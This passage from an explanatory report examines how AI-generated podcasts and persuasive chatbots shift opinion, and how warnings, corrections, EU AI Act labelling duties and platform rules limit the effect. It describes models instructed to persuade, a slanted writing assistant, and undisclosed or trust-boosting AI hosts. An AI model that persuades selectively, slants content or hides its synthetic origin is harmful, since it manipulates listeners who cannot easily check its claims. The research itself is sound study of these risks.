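If 47% of an episode's effect remains after a week, a weekly programme can move opinion by at most about 1.9 times as much as one episode does. If the effect halves every three weeks, as it roughly did after the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, about 79% remains after a week and the limit is nearly five times. For a daily programme with the same rate of fading, the limit is about 31 times. That last figure is hard to believe, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the hundredth episode has as much effect as the first.

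Baum and colleagues think a second exposure probably has less effect than the first. They tried to test this by giving some people two articles a week apart and others only one, but the results were far too imprecise to tell. Two Fox articles could have had nearly six times the effect of one, or nearly five times the effect in the opposite direction. They calculated that even if the second article worked as well as the first, detecting its contribution would take 11,028 people in the simplest design and 33,083 in the fullest, and more if it worked less well.

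An ordinary experiment that finds no accumulation is therefore weak evidence that none occurs. Accumulation is easier to detect in research on repetition, because each participant rates many statements and the effects are larger. Hassan and Barber traced how belief rises with the number of exposures with only about 50 people per experiment. We know much more about how the effects of repetition accumulate for trivia than for political opinions.

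More exposure can also turn some people against a message. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study that repeatedly exposed 845 people to messages about human-caused climate change. With repetition, people who viewed scientific authority favourably found the messages easier to understand and became more likely to support action on climate change. Those who viewed it unfavourably found the messages harder to follow and more tiring, and became less likely to support action. But in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, repetition made climate claims seem truer even to people who disagreed with them. The studies measured different things, and a claim can begin to seem true to someone even as they grow tired of the campaign repeating it.

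Outside the laboratory, some effects on opinion fade quickly. Bilotta and colleagues found that in the months before the 2020 House elections, voters' support for their representative rose by about one percentage point in the week after a day when the politician tweeted only to assign blame. The increase disappeared within two weeks. A politician can renew such an effect by tweeting every day, which isn't possible with a podcast that someone plays only once.

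### Reach compared with persuasiveness

The total effect of a message is the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average change per person. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people usually determines the total effect, because it varies much more than the average change does. If so, an ordinary message with a huge audience will generally have a larger total effect than a very persuasive message with an ordinary audience.

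The table compares a programme that a million people half-hear to 10,000 conversations with a persuasive chatbot. All the numbers are invented, and opinion is scored from 0 to 100.

| | Background programme | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who take in the argument | 20% | 100% |
| Average shift among those people | 0.5 points | 7 points |
| Total shift | 100,000 points | 70,000 points |

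The programme has the larger total effect even though four-fifths of its audience miss the argument and the rest barely change their views. But if only 14% of the audience took in the argument, instead of 20%, the two totals would be equal.

A half-point shift rarely changes any one person's vote, but across 200,000 people it changes some, because some people are always close to the dividing line. If opinions are spread evenly over the scale, a half-point shift moves 0.5% of people across the middle, and a seven-point shift moves 7%. The programme then moves 1,000 people to the other side and the conversations move 700, the same ratio as before. If few people are near the middle, both numbers fall.

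Reach and persuasiveness may be related. *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness* (Tucker, 2012) describes tests in which people saw either a video advertisement for a product or an unrelated one, then said how likely they were to buy the product. Advertisements with more views did less to make people want to buy. A video may spread because it is funny or outrageous, which does little to sell the product. This weakens the reach argument only if persuasiveness falls about as fast as the audience grows. An advertisement with ten times the views and half the effect per viewer still has five times the total effect.

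Reaching the million listeners is a larger difficulty. Inception Point AI's podcasts averaged about 69 downloads per episode, so a million downloads would take roughly 14,500 episodes. The company could have produced that many in five weeks at its 2025 pace. But its episodes covered thousands of subjects, from cranberries to celebrity biographies, and they would match the programme in the table only if they all made the same argument.

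### Easy to produce, hard to persuade

Political scientists Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that fears about AI's influence on what people see and believe "are likely to outstrip reality." They expect AI mostly to reinforce existing habits, so most people will still consume little political news, however much of it AI systems write. They also expect that changing public opinion durably and on a large scale will remain difficult.

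They do expect some effects. AI makes it cheaper to produce material and monitor people, which matters most for groups and governments that previously lacked the staff for this work. States that control AI development may also build their preferred version of events into the technology.

Their view of production has good support. False stories were already easy to write before language models, and most went unnoticed. After a Russian propaganda site adopted AI, it published more articles on more topics, and readers found them as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones, according to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*. The extra articles help the propagandists much more if they bring the site more readers than if they only give the same readers more to choose from.

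Not everyone thinks exposure will stay the same. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) describes "a new era of ambient synthetic content" across most social media sites, and attributes it to wider distribution as well as cheaper production. Still, people have only so many hours in which to listen. In the Croatian villages with Serbian radio, people tuned in to Croatian stations less often. New programmes mostly take time from old ones, so their effect depends on what they replace:

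$$\text{extra false claims heard} = H \times s \times (a - h)$$

Here $H$ is the total hours people listen, $s$ is the share of those hours taken by AI-made audio, $a$ is the number of false claims per hour in AI-made audio, and $h$ is the number per hour in whatever it replaces.

People in Britain listen to about 105 million hours of podcasts a week. This example uses an invented percentage and invented error rates. If AI-made shows took 1% of that time and contained three false claims an hour, and the shows they replaced contained one, people would hear 2.1 million extra false claims a week. That is an average of one for every 50 hours of podcast listening. If the AI-made shows replaced careless human-made ones with four false claims an hour, people would hear fewer false claims than before.

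The formula doesn't include the number of episodes, so publishing twice as many matters only if people spend more time on them. The sceptics' position and the reach argument both imply this. They also imply that large numbers of unheard podcasts will change very little, and that an AI-written script matters much more on a station or channel that already has an audience, because nobody has to be persuaded to try a new show.

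The sceptics' case is weaker for background listening than for political news. The Croats who tuned in for old songs heard politics they hadn't sought, and some of them apparently voted differently. A person who avoids the news may still hear a slanted account of a war in a bedtime history video. Much of what she hears there isn't political, and a lack of interest in politics doesn't protect her from false claims about other subjects, such as a bicycle race.

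Nyhan and colleagues' concern about states that control AI is also a reason that small audiences can matter. If thousands of unrelated producers use one model to write their scripts, a slant in that model can appear in all their shows, even though none of them intended it. If their audiences don't overlap, 30,000 shows with 30 listeners each reach as many people as one show with 900,000.

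## What reduces the effect, and what the rules require

Telling people that a claim is false when they first encounter it, or soon afterwards, can cancel or reverse the effect of repetition. General warnings are less reliable, and most of the tested remedies need the person's attention. Since August 2026, European law has required labels on some synthetic audio, but a bedtime history programme with an invented narrator probably does not need one. Apple's podcast rules cover more of these shows.

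### Warnings before listening

It is unclear whether warning the cook before the programme starts would reduce the effect of repetition. In the results that Ye and colleagues pooled, repetition had an effect of 0.34 when researchers had told participants beforehand that some statements might be false, and 0.44 when they hadn't, but this difference was not reliable after allowing for other features of the studies. A warning just before the final truth ratings made almost no difference (0.38 with it and 0.37 without).

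Jalbert and colleagues got a more encouraging result in 2020. According to Ye and colleagues, a warning weakened the effect of repetition, but only if it came with the reading instructions, before people saw the statements. This result probably deserves more weight than the pooled one on whether warnings can help at all, because an experiment can compare people who differ only in whether they got a warning, and a comparison across studies can't. Ye and colleagues also couldn't classify 162 of their 366 results, and they left out studies of deliberate attempts to reduce the effect, so some of the warnings they counted may have been a passing line in the instructions. They suggest that a warning also adds little when people already have to rate each statement's truth. Warnings don't protect people fully, since participants in Fazio and colleagues' text-message study had one and still came to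 believe false statements more.

A warning that AI systems may be trying to persuade has done better, at least in typed conversations. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants gave an opinion, chatted with a model instructed to change it, then gave their opinion again. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political topics in the second. Some participants first read a short paragraph explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively.

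The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Telling people which side the model would take had no detectable further effect. People who read a warning trusted generative AI about as much as those who didn't.

The figure of one half is approximate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the warning reduced movement by about 2 points on average, while people without a warning moved by about 8. Those averages weight the experiments differently, but they suggest a reduction of less than half. The figure could also be too low, because the models mostly argued against people's initial answers, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. A warning can't prevent that drift, so this one may have blocked more than half of the real persuasion.

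Warnings did not protect people who wrote with Williams-Ceci and colleagues' slanted assistant, and labels naming an AI author barely reduce a message's influence. One possible reason warnings worked better in Orchinik and Rand's chats is that a person in a chat can question each argument as it arrives, while a writer is busy with her own sentences. Someone who is cooking while AI-generated media plays is more like the writer. Orchinik and Rand's participants had also passed attention checks and replied to the model at least three times. They gave their final opinions straight after the chat, so nobody knows whether the protection would last three weeks.

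### Signs of falsehood during the programme

In 40 of the pooled results, participants got some sign during the first part of the experiment that a statement was false. Repetition then made statements seem slightly less true on average (−0.18), whereas it made them seem more true (0.43) when there was no sign either way. A repeated statement with a sign of falsehood would be rated truer than a new one about 45% of the time.

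Ye and colleagues also compared types of sign, though some types rest on very few results.

| Sign that a statement was false | Number of results | Reported figure | Implied effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label, such as "disputed by fact-checkers" | 5 | 0.04 | about 0.47 |
| A qualifier, such as "it is unlikely that" | 7 | −0.57 | about −0.14 |
| An unreliable source | 16 | −0.73 | about −0.30 |
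| A correction straight after the statement | 2 | −0.91 | about −0.48 |
| A correction at the end of the first part | 7 | −1.12 | about −0.69 |

The reported figures seem to be changes from 0.43, the effect when there is no sign, so the last column adds each of them to that number. If they were the effects themselves, four of the five would be far below the overall average of −0.18, and the few results for labels couldn't raise the average that much. An effect of 0.04 would also mean that labels had almost eliminated the effect of repetition, but Ye and colleagues conclude that labels had no reliable influence.

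The wording of labels may partly explain their poor results. Ye and colleagues cite research in which calling a story "disputed" did little, while calling it "false" eliminated the effect. The results for the two kinds of correction are too close, and too few, to say that waiting until the end works better.

Attributing statements to unreliable sources reduced the effect in experiments where, for example, participants learned that every statement in a woman's voice was false. Listeners can't similarly assume that every statement in a synthetic voice is false, because many AI-made shows copy accurate reporting.

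Signs of truth may increase the effect of repetition. The effect was 0.70 with them, which was larger than with no sign, but that difference disappeared under one set of assumptions about missing data. A narrator who keeps telling listeners that "historians agree" might therefore strengthen their belief in the next claim, whether or not it is true.

Spoken signs have two drawbacks for background listening. The cook has to hear the sign as well as the claim, and an extractor fan can drown out the start of a sentence like "it is a myth that the Tour de France...". The publisher also has to know that the claim is false, and would then normally cut it. Spoken signs are more useful in news programmes, which have to report what politicians say even when it is wrong.

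The cook could also ask herself whether each claim is true. That removes most of the effect of repetition for a day or two, but it takes attention away from her cooking.

### Corrections afterwards

A correction can reach people after the programme, when they are free to read it. But the "delayed" corrections in the pooled results came during the same session as the claims and went to people still taking part in an experiment.

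People often keep reasoning from a claim after it has been retracted, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that a correction works better if it supplies an alternative explanation. "The Tour de France stopped during both world wars" is therefore a better correction than "the Tour has not run every year since 1903", and it also avoids repeating the false claim. The paper cites evidence that retractions can backfire when people's attention is divided, though Ye and colleagues think the general fear of backfiring is overstated.

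Chatbots can correct people individually, and Rani and colleagues tested whether such corrections also teach people to spot falsehoods on their own. In each of three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged four news headlines with pictures, half of them fabricated. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that searched the web and argued for the right answer, and finally judged new items without help.

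Accuracy on the discussed items rose by 21 percentage points on average. But on the new items, people were 15 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more of the fabricated ones. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to depend on the chatbot or were tired after using it.

The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so people might have become less accurate because they were bored with the task. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 7 points lower in week four than in week zero, a drop that could be due to chance. The study found no sign that people learned to detect fakes, and only weak evidence that they got worse. The benefit during the chats may be smaller in daily life, because the researchers first tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six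 it got wrong.

The effect of a correction can last even if no skill does. Rani and colleagues describe an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which talking with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without giving counterevidence. Participants in the experiment stated the belief they wanted to discuss, but the cook has no reason to ask a chatbot about the Tour because she doesn't suspect that anything is wrong.

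### What could reach a busy listener

| Remedy | What the listener has to do | How it could reach her |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Take it in, then stay sceptical | Spoken in about 20 seconds, or on screen when she presses play |
| Judging each claim | Pay attention throughout | Only through her own effort |
| Sign that a claim is false | Hear it together with the claim | Spoken by the narrator |
| Correction | Connect it with what she heard | Sent to her phone, or read out in the next episode |
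| Chat with an AI system | Suspect the claim and ask | On request |
| Hiding or removing the show | Nothing | Before she hears it |

Written corrections look the most promising of the remedies that leave the programme online. Podcast apps record which episodes people play, so an app could send a two-line correction to everyone who played the Tour episode. Some of them would never have absorbed the false claim, which is another reason to state only the true version. An experiment could send such corrections to half of a show's audience and ask everyone about the claim a month later.

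Someone has to find an error before it can be corrected. A company that publishes most of its episodes without listening to them is unlikely to find it, and the listeners who would benefit most from a correction are the least likely to have noticed the mistake and reported it.

### What European law requires on labels

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out when people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system or its output. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force six days earlier, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of these transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

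Two of the duties matter most for podcasts and narrated videos. One requires companies that provide tools for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. It has applied to new tools since August, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for tools already on the market. Listeners can't hear the mark, so it helps them only if their podcast app alerts them to it or uses it to decide what to play next.

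The second duty applies to whoever uses the tool to publish something. They must disclose deepfakes, which Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* describes as images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic. They must also label certain AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

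Because of how a deepfake is defined, the rule on audio protects listeners more from mistaking a cloned voice for the real person than from believing what they hear from an invented one. The episodes in which a cloned voice impersonated Sanderson Jones would clearly need a label. "Thy", the Sydney presenter whose voice came from a real employee, would probably need one too if she broadcast in the EU. A generic narrator who resembles nobody in particular probably wouldn't, even if the history he narrates is full of mistakes. The duty on text may not cover him either, since listeners hear his script rather than read it.

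The disclosure must come by the time a person is first exposed to the material, which for a podcast probably means the opening seconds. A code of practice explains how companies can comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June and describes it as voluntary. One part covers machine-readable marks, including those in audio, and the other covers labels. Publishers who sign up agree to use an icon designed by the Commission or an equivalent label. People who listen without looking at a screen won't see an icon, so the equivalent label would have to be spoken.

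Breaking the transparency rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL. FEDIL also says that material published before the duties took effect doesn't need a label. Platforms can therefore keep autoplaying the many older AI-narrated history videos without labels.

### The ban on subliminal techniques

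Article 5 of the Act prohibits some uses of AI outright, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) dates these bans from 2 February 2025. One of them sounds as if it might cover background listening, because it concerns subliminal techniques. It applies only when all of the following conditions hold:

- **Technique.** The AI system works beneath a person's awareness, or is purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
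- **Decision.** It materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- **Harm.** The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An ordinary history programme probably meets none of the conditions. The cook isn't listening closely, but she can hear the narrator and could follow him at any moment if she put down the knife. His mistake about the Tour isn't deliberate, and nodding along with a colleague at lunch harms nobody.

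The ban could apply to a publisher who hid spoken instructions beneath music, too quietly for anyone to notice, or who deliberately played false medical advice to people as they fell asleep. The publisher wouldn't need to have intended the distortion, because the ban covers a technique's effects as well as its purpose. But a regulator would have to connect the audio to listeners' decisions and to serious harm. Repetition has a small average effect across many people, which is hard to prove for any one listener. The ban also covers groups, so evidence from a whole audience might count.

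### What podcast platforms require

Apple's disclosure rule is broader than the EU's. Under Apple's *Content Requirements*, anyone who generates podcast audio or video with AI, including synthetic voices and invented hosts, must disclose it prominently both in the content and in the written details of every episode and show. The rule applies whether or not the voice resembles a real person, so the bedtime narrator needs a disclosure too. An earlier version applied only when AI had generated "a material portion" of the audio, and let creators disclose it for each episode "and/or" show.

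The rule still doesn't cover AI-written scripts that a person reads aloud, although listeners could pick up the same false claims from them. A separate rule forbids using AI to mislead, for instance by fabricating news stories. Apple may label or remove shows that break its rules.

A disclosure can also serve as advertising. Podnews quotes the opening of Inception Point AI's wellness shows, in which the host says that being an AI lets her discuss sensitive subjects "without judgment, agenda or projection". Listeners learn that she is an AI and, in the same sentence, hear a reason to trust her more. In its Spanish biographies, the company never told listeners that the content was AI-generated.

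Spotify focuses on identity. In *Building a More Trusted Podcast Experience for Creators and Listeners*, it promises to remove shows that imitate another host without permission, by voice cloning or any other method. It also introduced "Verified by Spotify" badges for shows it can confirm are the official presence of a creator, publisher or brand. The announcement sets no general requirement to label AI-made podcasts. The "AI Persona" badges that Spotify announced in August are for profiles posing as human musicians (NPR, *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*, 2026). All these badges appear on a screen, and none indicates whether a programme is accurate.

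Spotify has also acted against more than 57,000 podcast episodes that promoted drugs, often through links to supposed online pharmacies, according to the Joint Economic Committee Minority's *Prescription for Harm* (2026), a report for US Senator Maggie Hassan. Spotify concluded that the episodes were meant to push websites up search rankings. Most contained little or no speech, so this was not a large clean-up of false speech. Some had a few seconds of a computerised voice, but it is unclear how many were AI-made.

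Spotify said that 94% of these podcasts had no streams and 99% had fewer than ten. Removing them may have protected people who would have found the links through a search engine, but it can't have changed many listeners' beliefs. In 2025, Spotify acted against more than 3,500 podcast accounts over drug-related content, compared with 87 the year before. Most or all of those actions came after press reports in May. Senate staff themselves found an AI-generated podcast about sedatives, supposedly by a real psychiatrist. Its calm medical talk is more likely to mislead a listener than seven seconds of advertising.

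The Podcast Index tries to catch shows earlier by publishing a list of new feeds that its software has marked as spam, phishing or "low-effort AI". Apps and hosting companies can use the list to decide what to carry. This kind of filtering requires no effort from the listener, so it suits background listening better than any label does.

Its weakness is that the detector can flag human-made shows by mistake. If it did so for one in ten, it would have wrongly flagged nearly 700 in the nine days of feeds that the Index counted in spring 2026. New podcasters would suffer most because they have no audience yet to vouch for them. An app could limit the damage by leaving flagged shows in its search results but keeping them out of autoplay, which selects programmes for people who may be busy or asleep.
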